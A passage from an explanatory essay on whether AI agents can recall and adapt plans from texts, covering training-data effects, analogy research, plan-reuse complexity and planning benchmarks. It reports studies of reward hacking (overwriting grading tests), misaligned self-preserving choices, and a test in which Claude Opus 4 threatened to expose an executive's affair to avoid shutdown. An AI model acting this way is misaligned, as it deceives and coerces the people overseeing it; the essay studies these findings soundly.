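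After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 got at most 6% of answers right, against 2% before training, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. After training on 300 different paraphrases of each description, it got 17% right. The task was harder when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, because the model then had to combine information from two documents. The best model got 9% right on this version. Even the smallest models could learn to repeat the descriptions, but they were much worse at acting on them.

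Those scores are low, but they come from very old models, and an agent that can write out its reasoning has an easier task because it can state the fact before using it. The effect of paraphrasing probably matters more. People have paraphrased the famous stratagems for centuries, so training text contains them in many wordings, the form from which a model learns best.

In another experiment, a model came closer to borrowing a plan. The researchers took a model trained on descriptions of Pangolin, asked it to write film reviews as Pangolin, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. Cheerful reviews earned up to 1 point, and any reply in German earned 10 more, though the prompt never mentioned German. After 500 training steps, the model answered in German 88% of the time. A second model, trained without those descriptions, never found the bonus. The descriptions led the first model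 to try German and the rewards reinforced it, much as the moderate version of the argument would predict.

Berglund and colleagues also found that a model they trained had learned a link in only one direction, which could matter a good deal for recall. After training on a sentence of the form "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014", the model did not produce Smith's name when asked who had been mayor. A book about Troy describes the horse and then draws the lesson about guards, but an agent facing guards has to recall the horse. Texts that start from the obstacle, as a troubleshooting manual does, may therefore be easier to recall than stories, though the researchers did not test stories.

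The researchers also gave models conflicting claims from two invented news sources, with examples showing which source was usually right. When one source was right 75% of the time, the model's answers matched that source's claims about new chatbots 92% of the time. This is encouraging for an agent learning from unreliable books if the training text shows which books are right, but nothing shows which of the three accounts of the Schlieffen Plan is right.

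Berglund and colleagues speculate that larger models may memorize the gist of many human plans so compactly that a model could plan by referring to them internally, without writing anything down. That would make borrowed plans hard to spot by reading an agent's reasoning. But *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for many out-of-context reasoning results, which is that the extra training amounts to adding the same push towards a general concept whatever the prompt. Such a push can change a model's behaviour a lot without giving it a plan.

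### Texts that change what a model tends to do

Reading about something can make a person more inclined to try it or better at doing it. Someone who reads many heist novels may become more tempted by burglary but still be unable to pick a lock. Most experiments on how text affects models' behavior measure inclination, so they are not evidence that models learn to carry out plans.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by defeating the purpose of the task, for example by overwriting the test that grades its code. They generated one set of documents describing the company's model Claude as prone to reward hacking and another describing Claude as never doing it. Neither set contained a demonstration. Training their largest model on the first set raised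 its rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while training it on the second set instead lowered the rate to 3.5%.

More serious behaviour stayed rare. Attempts to overwrite the test rose from 0.02% to 0.09% in a smaller model, and realistic further training removed that increase, although weaker effects on milder behaviour sometimes remained. The documents also seem to have made the models slightly less capable, since the models wrote correct code less often afterwards. The researchers call the work preliminary, and they used about 150 million tokens about the cheating Claude, far more text on one theme than a model's training data would normally contain.

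In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text from the start of training. They built four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in their training text about AI. They then gave each version thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers wanted in a way that would help the AI survive or gain power. For some scenarios, the researchers had also generated documents in which an AI faced a similar choice.

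| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to scenarios that none of the documents covered. The documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned choices only slightly, and only on questions they matched. After every version went through the same later training, the model trained on the misaligned-AI documents made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. The results come from a small model answering two-way questions, so they show which option it predicts an AI assistant would pick.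 It may have learned nothing about how to carry out either option.

In a 2025 test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 read an invented company's email, discovered that an executive who was about to shut the model down was having an affair, and threatened to reveal it. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that the model "most likely learned" such behaviour through science fiction stories. This explanation is a guess, and the experiment by Tice and colleagues supports it only in part, because removing talk of AI helped but adding more bad examples did little.

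Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that further training on stories about AIs behaving admirably, and on documents about the principles the company wrote for Claude, improved conduct in tests that looked nothing like those texts. In related work, Anthropic trained two open models on documents explaining a set of rules and then on examples of following them. Misaligned behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither the explanations nor the examples alone came close to these results.

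Models can pick up traits from human characters as well as from AI ones. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on very short stories in which human helpers had an odd trait, such as talking about bees whenever somebody told them not to do something, and then checked whether the AI assistant showed the same trait in ordinary conversation. When the helpers in the stories turned harmful after an insult, the assistant did too. This is relevant to strategy texts because most of the schemers in them are human. However, ordinary fiction is likely to have a weaker and more mixed effect, because real novels don't give every helpful character the same vice.

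None of these experiments shows that reading about a scheme makes a model better at carrying it out. In the blackmail test, for instance, the designers had put evidence of the affair in the inbox for the model to find. If stories played a part, they affected whether the model would use that evidence.

### Taking the texts away

Researchers can find out what a body of text contributes to a model's competence by training a model without it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports the main experiment of this kind. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology text that might help someone make a weapon, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest, and compared them with models trained on all of the text.

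The filtered models did much worse on the removed subject but no worse on others. Most of the gap remained after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models had not picked up the missing knowledge from the rest of the web, which suggests that the particular texts matter for learning a technical subject.

But when the researchers put the missing information into the prompt, the filtered models could use it. They had lost the content and kept the ability to read and apply it. An agent that can search the web or open a file doesn't need to have a plan in its weights, and whoever hands it the right procedure has also solved its recall problem. (How much such procedures add to success is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

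Filtering would work much less well on stratagems. Knowledge about viruses is concentrated in technical writing with its own vocabulary, so a filter can find it. Deception and bribery appear in novels, court reports, histories and complaints about colleagues, and a model trained without these would be of little use. Anthropic has studied a less drastic alternative, which confines risky knowledge to modules that a developer can switch off, but this also depends on locating the knowledge.

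### The general and the tumour

An agent that knows the right story may not think of it unless told that the story is relevant. Psychologists have tested this in people since at least 1980, when Gick and Holyoak, in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a medical puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker.

A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. A ray can destroy it, but at the necessary strength the ray also destroys the healthy tissue on the way in. A weaker ray harms neither the tissue nor the tumour. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

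Some of the students had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to the fortress, but all are mined so that small groups can pass and a large force will set off the explosives. The general divides his army and sends a small group down each road, timed to arrive together. The same plan works with X-rays, although they have little in common with soldiers.

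In one experiment, 8% of the students without a story found the converging-rays solution, compared with 76% of those who had the story in front of them and were told to use it. The instruction didn't explain how the story was relevant, so most people could work out the parallel themselves once they knew to use the story.

Another experiment separated knowing the story from noticing that it applied. Gick and Holyoak had 27 students memorize the story about the general along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a test of memory. After a short break, they all got the tumour problem. Twelve were also told that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of them solved it. Of the 15 who weren't told this, 3 solved it, but 2 of those gave only part of the solution and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one had noticed the connection. Forgetting doesn't explain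 the difference, because both groups had recalled about three-quarters of the story when tested on it.

Results vary between experiments. The textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy* reports that about 10% of people solve the problem without the story, 30% after reading it, and 75% to 92% with the hint. Since about 10% would have solved it anyway, the 30% overstates how many recalled the story and used it.

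A story can also narrow what people think of. Among students with no story, 28% suggested solutions of a different type, such as protecting the healthy tissue, but only 2% of those using the story about the general did. In this puzzle the story happened to lead to a good answer. But when Gick and Holyoak asked another group to solve the general's problem themselves, 24 of the 45 students suggested sending small groups down one road, one after another. Ten of those then applied the same plan to the tumour and proposed spreading the radiation over time, which would not work because the healthy tissue would receive as much radiation as the tumour.

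Gick and Holyoak later tried to get people to notice the connection without a hint, in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983). Asking people to summarize the story, stating its principle or adding a diagram didn't help much, but having them read two different stories with the same solution did. They proposed that comparing two cases leaves the reader with a general method, which they call a schema, without the soldiers or other details specific to one story. This fits the Pangolin result, where varied wording worked and repetition didn't, although the two experiments differ greatly in almost every other way.

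The second story did not always help. Spencer and Weisberg (1986) found that people who had read two stories did not use them spontaneously when the problem came up in a different context from the reading. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) found that people did better on the problem when they had written down better similarities between the stories. The effect of the hint has held up well. In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt repeated the original study and found the effect again.

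Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) report in *Reviving inert knowledge* that people are usually reminded of an earlier case by surface features, such as similar characters and settings. They also found that people who compared two examples of a negotiation at the time of recall became better at retrieving cases with the same structure from their own past, so forming the general idea can help even after the earlier case is in memory.

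### Whether language models notice

*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) points out that the memory a language model has to search is normally its training data. This is far larger than a set of three stories read earlier the same afternoon.

The tumour problem is now a poor test of recall. Psychology textbooks print it alongside the story of the general and the fortress, so a recent model may have memorized the answer. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) tested GPT-3, which showed no sign of knowing it. Given the problem alone, GPT-3 suggested injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. When the fortress story came first, it proposed the converging rays, and when asked, it matched the general with the doctor and the army with the rays. It did less well on a children's puzzle paired with a story about a genie moving jewels between two bottles.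 It could name the main parallels when asked but couldn't use them to find a suitable solution. Both stories were already in the prompt, so GPT-3 didn't have to recall them.

*Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) provides the most direct test without a hint, comparing people with GPT-4. When the radiation story was the right source for solving a new problem, GPT-4 reported using it in 0 of 15 cases, and people reported using it in 3 of 48. The paper concludes that people did better, though both struggled.

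Those numbers are too small to show much of a difference between GPT-4 and people. If GPT-4 had noticed the story at the human rate of about 6%, it would have scored 0 out of 15 more than a third of the time. People claimed to have used the story in 4 of 59 cases (about 7%) where it was the wrong one, so they were no more likely to report using it when it fitted than when it didn't. With a hint, GPT-4 found nearly all the plausible sources but often applied wrong ones that looked similar on the surface, while people picked fewer and chose better. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and much stronger models have replaced it, so the test is a weak guide to what an agent would notice now.

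In other tests, the model picks the matching story from a list, so it doesn't have to recall one. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a benchmark, Analogical Reasoning over Narratives, on which models do well when the true match also looks similar on the surface but struggle even then when it doesn't. An agent that needs to recall the Trojan horse to get past a mail filter has a harder task, because the two situations look different and it has no list to choose from.

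*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) uses Gick and Holyoak's results to argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. This is a fair defence of the machines' intelligence, but it doesn't reassure anyone who is relying on an agent to find the right precedent by itself, or who worries that it might.

A simple way to improve the odds of recall is analogical prompting, in which the user asks the model to come up with a relevant example before it tackles the problem. *When Models Know More Than They Say* reports that this beat ordinary step-by-step prompting, particularly in larger models such as GPT-4. An agent's developer could put the instruction into every prompt, or the agent could learn to prompt itself this way, as many reasoning models may already do. The instruction is a weaker hint than the students got, though, because they knew that one of three stories would help.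 A model told only to think of precedents has to choose from everything it has learned, and testing each candidate against the problem takes computation.

### When the wrong precedent comes to mind

Statesmen have often had a bad precedent come easily to mind. This can be worse than recalling nothing, because a planner who recalls nothing at least knows that there is work to do.

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials decided to escalate the Vietnam War in 1965. The officials compared Vietnam with several earlier crises, and Khong thinks the Korean War influenced them most. In both cases, a communist north threatened a non-communist south in a divided Asian country. American troops had saved the south in Korea, but China entered that war when American forces pushed far into the north. Khong argues that the memory of China's entry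 helps explain why the officials chose gradual bombing and a limited ground war over something more drastic.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, set out the differences between the Korean and Vietnam wars in a long memorandum in October 1964. South Korea had a stable government and an army willing to fight, and the United States had gone in under a United Nations mandate after an open invasion across a border. South Vietnam had none of this, and much of the war there was an insurgency. Ball thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide. His colleagues answered, correctly, that France had been a colonial power fighting an unpopular war, which made the comparison easier to dismiss.

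Khong argues that historical analogies helped officials choose a policy, while sceptics say politicians choose first and find a parallel to sell the policy afterwards. He points out that the officials used the same analogies in private, where they had only each other to persuade, and that the Korean analogy fits the particular options they chose as well as the general decision to fight. He doesn't claim that analogies were the only cause, and it's hard to see how anyone could establish exactly how much they contributed.

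Richard Neustadt and Ernest May collected many such cases in *Thinking in Time* (1986). In one, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died in early 1976 of a swine flu that scientists thought was related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. With 1918 in mind, the government set out to vaccinate the entire country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme in December, after reports linking the vaccine to a paralysing illness. The pandemic never came, though preparing for one may still have been sensible given what anyone knew in the spring. But the memory of 1918 made the worst case seem much more probable than the evidence did.

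Neustadt and May recommend that before relying on a precedent, people write down how it resembles the present situation and how it differs, and separate what they know about that situation from what is unclear and what they are only presuming. Language models especially need this precaution because they learn from human writing, which covers Munich and Pearl Harbor far more often than obscure cases that might fit better. An agent could produce the lists in seconds, but it would still have to find out which differences matter, and the lists might not change its decision, just as George Ball's list in 1964 did not stop his colleagues from escalating the war in Vietnam.

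## Adapting an old plan to a new problem

An agent that has recalled a promising precedent still has to adapt it, because the old plan started from a different position or aimed at a slightly different goal. Computer scientists who study planning have found, on problems they can define exactly, that adapting a plan often takes less work than making a new one, though this is not guaranteed.

### Defining and checking a plan

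A planning problem in this sense has four parts: conditions, actions, a start and a goal. A condition is a statement that is true or false at any moment, such as "the bridge is standing". An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the conditions it makes true or false. The start lists the conditions that hold at the outset, and the goal lists those that must hold at the end. A plan is a finite sequence of actions. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, define what a plan leads to one action at a time, roughly like this:

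Result(S, a) = (S ∪ add(a)) − del(a) if S satisfies the preconditions of a, and undefined otherwise

S is the set of conditions that are true now, add(a) is the set that action a makes true, and del(a) is the set it makes false. Applying Result to each action in turn, starting each time from the state the last action produced, gives the final state. A plan solves the problem if no step is undefined and the final state satisfies the goal. Result plays the same role as the world model f in LeCun's formula, except that someone has written out all the rules.

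Suppose a relief convoy has to take food from a depot to a camp across a river. Last year's convoy loaded the trucks, drove to the river, crossed the bridge, drove to the camp and unloaded. This year the bridge is down, but there is a ferry, currently waiting on the far bank. The planner has these actions to choose from:

| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load trucks | Trucks at depot, food at depot | Food on trucks | Food at depot |
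| Drive to river | Trucks at depot | Trucks on near bank | Trucks at depot |
| Cross bridge | Trucks on near bank, bridge standing | Trucks on far bank | Trucks on near bank |
| Call ferry | Ferry on far bank | Ferry on near bank | Ferry on far bank |
| Take ferry | Trucks on near bank, ferry on near bank | Trucks on far bank, ferry on far bank | Trucks on near bank, ferry on near bank |
| Drive to camp | Trucks on far bank | Trucks at camp | Trucks on far bank |
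| Unload | Trucks at camp, food on trucks | Food at camp | Food on trucks |

An agent can check last year's plan by going through its steps in order and keeping track of what is true after each one. Loading works because the trucks and the food are at the depot. Driving to the river also works and puts the trucks on the near bank. The plan fails at the third step, which needs a standing bridge. The check also shows that a repair must get the trucks from the near bank to the far one. The ferry would do that if it were on the near bank, so someone has to call it first. The repaired plan is to load, drive to the river, call the ferry, take it across, drive to the camp and unload.

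The new plan keeps four of the five old steps, drops one (crossing the bridge) and adds two (calling and taking the ferry). Saetti and Scala (2025), in *Optimally stable plan repair*, measure the distance between two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them, so the distance here is three.

Now suppose the trucks must also be at the depot at the end, in case it has to be evacuated. They carry only enough fuel to reach the camp, and no action in the table brings them back, so every plan that drives them away fails. The food can still go by boat, since one has been at the depot's quay all along. The new plan is to load the boat, sail to a landing below the camp and carry the food up. It keeps none of the repaired plan's six steps, and the distance between the two plans is nine. Adding one condition to the goal required replacing the whole plan, although the change in the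 bridge, which looked more serious, removed only one old step.

Checking any of these plans takes a few moments, but finding one can take much more work. With ten actions (seven in the table and three for the boat), there are a million possible sequences of six. A sensible planner never considers most of them, since most fail immediately, but each extra step still multiplies the number of possible sequences by ten, while adding only one step to the work of checking a plan.

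Checking a repaired plan takes little computation, but it still means projecting every step forward, and the projection is only as good as the rules it uses. If the ferry takes only empty trucks and the planner's rules omit this, the repaired plan passes the check and the convoy gets stuck at the river. The record of last year's convoy doesn't help, because that convoy never used the ferry. Projecting a changed plan forward is simulation, though of one path instead of many. This is a problem for the strong version of the argument about ready-made plans, which claims that texts replace simulation.

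### Why reuse comes without a guarantee

Computer scientists rank problems by how fast the work can grow, in the worst case, as the problem gets bigger. If the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, the problem is polynomial, which usually means manageable. For a problem in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but finding one may take far longer. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as these. The class PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Its hardest problems, called PSPACE-complete, are probably harder than the NP-complete ones.

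Deciding whether a planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. A problem with 20 true-or-false conditions has about a million possible states, and each new condition doubles that number. In bad cases, even the shortest plan passes through a large share of those states.

Nebel and Koehler's first result is that modifying an old plan is, in general, no easier than planning from scratch. If a method could quickly modify any old plan to fit any new problem, it could also plan from scratch quickly by starting with an empty plan.

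Even when the old and new problems are similar, adapting the old plan is not guaranteed to be easier than planning from scratch. Suppose a method could quickly update a plan whenever the goal gained one condition. It could then solve a whole problem by starting with an empty plan and an empty goal, adding the real goal's conditions one at a time, and updating the plan once for each. So wherever planning is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard, updating a plan for one extra condition must also be hard, at least in some cases. This holds for any way of modifying the old plan, including discarding most of it.

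Many people take adapting a plan to mean keeping as much of it as possible. Nebel and Koehler call this conservative modification and show that it is PSPACE-complete in general, like planning itself. For some kinds of problem, planning from scratch takes polynomial time but conservative modification is NP-complete, even when the old and new problems start from the same state and their goals differ in one condition.

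The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the old plan. For each true-or-false variable in the puzzle, the plan contains one step that rules out "true" and another that rules out "false". The new goal can be reached only if at least one value stays open for every variable and the open values satisfy the puzzle. A planner that starts from scratch can finish quickly by omitting all those steps, which leaves both values open for every variable. But if it has to keep half of the steps, it must choose which half, and choosing correctly amounts to solving the puzzle.

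The convoy's planner could have a milder version of the same problem. If it had orders to keep as many of the truck plan's steps as possible, it would have to rule out every way of getting the trucks home, such as carrying drums of fuel or having someone tow them, before it could settle on the boat. Those orders make sense if people have already hired the drivers and warned the villages on the route, but much less sense if the only reason for using an old plan was to save thought.

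Before an agent with a library of plans can adapt one, it must also decide which thing in the old problem corresponds to which thing in the new one. Nebel and Koehler show that finding the best match is NP-hard even if it only has to line up the goals. Their tests used Blocksworld, a standard toy problem in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. Eight blocks can correspond to eight other blocks in 40,320 ways, and SPA, a plan-reuse program that tried every mapping, already spent significant time on problems of that size.

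A second program, MRL, did the matching much faster when the problem was about email. Messages and mailboxes are different types of thing, so few mappings make sense. Reusing a plan saved time there, whereas in Blocksworld it always took MRL longer than planning from scratch. Most stratagems should resemble the email problem in this respect, since their elements, such as guards and a gift, are also different types of thing. But the Trojan horse helps a computer intruder only if he matches a wooden animal with an attachment, and once such matches are allowed, differences of type no longer narrow the search so much.

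SPA's results also depended on how similar the old problem was to the new one. For the most similar problems, modifying the old plan never took longer than making a new one. For less similar problems, it sometimes took more than five times as long.

### Where reuse pays

Worst-case results describe the hardest problems in a class, which a planner may never encounter. Nebel and Koehler say that reuse can still be faster in some situations. They also point out that working programs start their search from the old plan and discard whatever doesn't help, rather than keeping as much of it as possible.

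This approach, case-based planning, began with CHEF, a program Kristian Hammond wrote in the 1980s. CHEF created Chinese recipes by changing ones it had stored. In one case, it replaced the green beans in a beef recipe with broccoli. The substitution looked harmless until CHEF simulated the recipe and the broccoli came out soggy, because beef releases water as it cooks. CHEF then identified the cause, changed the recipe to cook the two separately, and stored the result so that it could anticipate the problem next time.

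A finished plan often doesn't show which parts are safe to change. Carbonell (1985), in *Derivational Analogy*, proposed storing a plan together with the reasoning that led to it. Veloso and Carbonell (1993), in *Derivational Analogy in PRODIGY*, built a program that does this automatically. As it solves a problem, it records the options at each decision, why it picked one, and why the others it tried failed. When given a similar problem, it checks whether the reasons for each decision still hold, copies the choices where they do, and replans the rest.

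One example is a rocket that must take two objects from one place to another but can fly only once. If a planner sends the first object alone, the rocket can't come back for the second. The working plan is to load both objects, fly, and unload both. Someone who reads only that plan can see that both objects are loaded before take-off, but not that they have to be. The planning program's record also includes the failed attempt and why it failed, which strategy texts often leave out.

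Veloso, in *Planning for Complex Tasks*, tested the method on 1,000 delivery problems with up to 20 goals each. Under a 350-second limit per problem, the planner solved all of them with stored cases to guide it and 458 without. On those 458, the stored cases cut the total running time by a factor of 3.6, although that figure doesn't seem to include the time spent finding the cases. The guided plan was longer in only 79 of the 458. The cases came from simpler problems that the planner had already solved in the same domain, under the same rules.

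Such successes seemed to contradict Nebel and Koehler's finding that modifying a plan can be harder than planning from scratch. Cox, Muñoz-Avila and Bergmann (2006), in *Case-based planning*, credit Au and colleagues with resolving this in 2002. The finding doesn't apply to replaying old decisions, because replay doesn't require the planner to keep as much of the old plan as it can. Nebel and Koehler's other finding, that no method of reuse can guarantee a gain in the worst case, still applies.

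In *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse*, de Haan, Roubickova and Szeider (2013) studied a simple kind of reuse in which the planner keeps the old plan whole and adds steps before and after it. They proved that this can be hard even when few steps are missing, contrary to what many people had assumed. If there are 1,000 actions to choose from, there are a quadrillion ways to fill a gap of five steps.

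Adapting an old plan becomes tractable when the added steps come from a small set of actions. A few actions can lead to only a limited number of states, so the planner can try them all, even if reaching the goal takes many steps. This holds even if the planner may also cut steps from either end of the old plan. But if the planner keeps the old actions in order and may insert new ones anywhere among them, the problem is no longer guaranteed to be tractable, even with few added steps and few actions to choose from.

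De Haan and colleagues suggest that adapting an old plan is promising when something goes wrong and limited resources leave only a few possible actions. For example, a convoy that arrives at the river and finds no bridge can call the ferry, wait or turn back, and once it is across, the rest of the old plan works. Saetti and Scala's repair method looks for the plan closest to the old one, a strict form of conservative modification, and it still beat replanning from scratch in many of their tests.

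An agent dealing with a company or an army has far more options than a convoy at a river, so a guarantee that depends on a short list of actions doesn't help much by itself. De Haan and colleagues conclude that a planner needs a way to guess which actions are worth considering. Kambhampati thinks language models are good at this because they contain knowledge about which actions exist and what people usually do. That knowledge might shorten the list considerably, but the shorter list could omit a repair that nobody writes about.

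### Planning when the names no longer help

If a language model produces a good plan for a delivery problem, it may have worked the plan out or it may be repeating one it has read. To find out which, researchers rename the actions and objects in the problem. In a renamed version of the convoy problem, "take ferry" might become "qzx4" and "near bank" might become "object 17", while the preconditions and effects stay the same. An ordinary planning program does just as well on the renamed version because it never used the meanings of the words, but a model that relied on remembered plans no longer has the familiar words as cues.

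Kambhampati's group built the best-known test of this kind, PlanBench, in 2022. It includes a version of Blocksworld with renamed actions, so that "pick up" becomes "attack" and "stack" becomes "overcome". The GPT-3 models of that year solved only a few per cent of the ordinary problems. In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems but less than 5% of the renamed ones. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved about 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the renamed ones.

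PlanBench's Blocksworld problems are small, with at most five blocks and solutions of no more than 16 steps, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The researchers tested models on 360 new problems from eight domains, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the full rules, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and a separate program checked every step of its answer. For comparison, the researchers ran three conventional planning programs for up to 30 minutes each per problem. The table includes the best of these, Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 International Planning Competition.

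| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 lost all of its successes when the names changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 6% of its successes. So Kambhampati's finding that language models can't assemble a plan by themselves no longer holds for the strongest models on this kind of problem. However, the models need large clusters of specialised chips, while conventional programs often finish in seconds on one processor.

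Random names don't rule out recall completely. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, for instance identifying a grid of things to push as Sokoban, a puzzle about moving boxes. With random names instead of ordinary ones, the model solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in those four domains and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised. The equal losses suggest that knowing the puzzle's name was of little use, because a model relying mainly on recognition should have lost fewer problems in the domains it recognised.

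In Blocksworld, the model did often borrow a well-known method, putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom. Like the slope formula in the study by Ruis and colleagues, this method is general. It makes a long plan much easier to produce because the planner hardly needs to look ahead, so plan length is a poor measure of foresight. Sokoban is a better measure because the player can push boxes but not pull them, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 Sokoban problems with ordinary names and 14 with random ones, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. The gap was larger in problems that involved coordinating several planetary rovers, where Gemini solved 16 and one of the conventional programs solved 34.

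These results make it hard to defend premise 3 of the sceptic's argument, that the newest language models don't simulate. A model that solves a Sokoban puzzle under random names, on paper and in one attempt, has presumably worked out what its moves would lead to. But the researchers gave it a complete and correct list of what every action needs and does. An agent planning against people has to supply that list itself, and the hardest entries concern how the people will respond. The tests show that a model can work out the results of its actions when it is given the rules, but not whether it would know a rule it wasn't given, such as that a ferry takes only empty trucks.

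Corrêa and colleagues also tested planning from scratch rather than repairing an old plan. This difference matters less than it might seem, because a planner that is free to drop an old plan can start again. If it can solve the new problem from scratch in reasonable time, a misleading precedent only delays it, as long as it recognizes that the precedent is misleading.

### Agents that reuse their own plans

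Some agents already keep a library of plans. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this to make agents cheaper to run. When a task arrives, a small language model reduces it to a keyword for what the user wants, such as "mean calculation". If the library has a plan under exactly that keyword, a small model fills in the details of the new task. Otherwise, a large, expensive model writes a new plan. If the result is correct, the system removes names and numbers from the new plan and stores the rest as a template.

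On average, this cut costs by about 50% and waiting time by about 27%, while keeping about 97% of the accuracy agents reached when the large model did all the planning. The tasks included questions about company finances and scientific papers, competition mathematics, and GAIA, a varied set of research tasks for agents. On GAIA, the small model alone got 19% right, the large model 38%, and the system with templates 37% at about a quarter of the large model's cost. Not all of the gain over the small model came from the templates, because the large model still did the planning whenever the library had no suitable template.

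On the financial questions, when the researchers gave the small model complete records of earlier runs instead of templates, its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 72% and the cost rose slightly. They explain that small models struggle with long, unfiltered records, so a larger model might have done better. At least for small models, the result favours texts that resemble doctrine over texts that resemble history.

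Accuracy also depended on how strictly the system matched tasks with templates. With exact matching, it found a template for 46% of the financial questions. When the researchers also accepted roughly similar keywords, it found one for 64% and costs halved, but accuracy dropped from 85.5% to 77%. Even exact matching may have lowered accuracy, because accuracy was 92% when the library had room for only one template, which the system could hardly ever use.

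All these templates came from the agent's own successes on the same kind of task. A plan borrowed from a strategy text fits the agent's task much more loosely, and it may never have worked for anyone.

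## What written procedures and hints add to an agent's success

The simplest way to measure how much a text helps an agent is to run the same agent on the same task with and without it. Researchers have tested procedures for specialist work, hint booklets for adventure games, software manuals and notes on breaking into computers this way. In these experiments the agent has the text in front of it or can easily open it, so it hardly has to recall anything. The results therefore show how much a text helps an agent that has already found the right one.

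### Skill files

A skill file is a written procedure that an agent can open while working on a particular type of task. It is usually a folder with instructions in ordinary language, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference documents. The agent first sees only the name and a short description of each file, then opens the ones that look useful.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a skill by four components: a test for when to use it, the procedure, a test for when to stop, and an interface through which an agent can call it. Most strategy texts lack the two tests. The story of the wooden horse, for example, describes what to do, but the reader has to decide when to try the trick and when to give up on it.

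In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, natural science and cybersecurity, to test whether skill files help. They estimate that a human specialist would need at least an hour for all but six of the tasks. A program marks each result as a pass or a fail. People who knew the field supplied the skill files, which could explain how to handle a class of problems but not give the answer to the task. Automatic checks rejected files that contained giveaways such as the task's filenames or expected outputs. The task instructions did not specify which skill file to use.

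The researchers tested 18 combinations of a language model and the software that connects it to tools. Each combination attempted every task three times with the files and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without the files to 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

Since the agents started from different levels, it helps to divide each gain by the room there was for improvement:

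g = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Here p₀ is the pass rate without the files and p₁ is the pass rate with them. The best agent, built on GPT-5.5, went from 51.5% to 67.3%, so g is 15.8/48.5, or about 33%, which means the files removed about a third of its failures. The average across the 18 combinations was 25.5%.

The 16.6-point gain probably overstates how much a good file would help on a randomly chosen task, because Li and colleagues excluded candidate tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. They also chose their files carefully. Public collections held about two million skill files when they counted, and most users will get files less polished than the ones tested.

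The most helpful files contained working scripts with sensible settings, the right data sources and their oddities, and the exact format that the checking program required. On one task about detecting network intrusions, such a file raised the pass rate from zero to 81.5%. People usually learn these details through trial and error, so the file lets the agent benefit from someone else's mistakes, although knowing the format a checking program requires is rather narrow knowledge. The agent still had to adapt the general procedure to its own data, run it and fix whatever broke. Agents seldom had trouble finding the file, and many of the remaining failures came after they had opened it.

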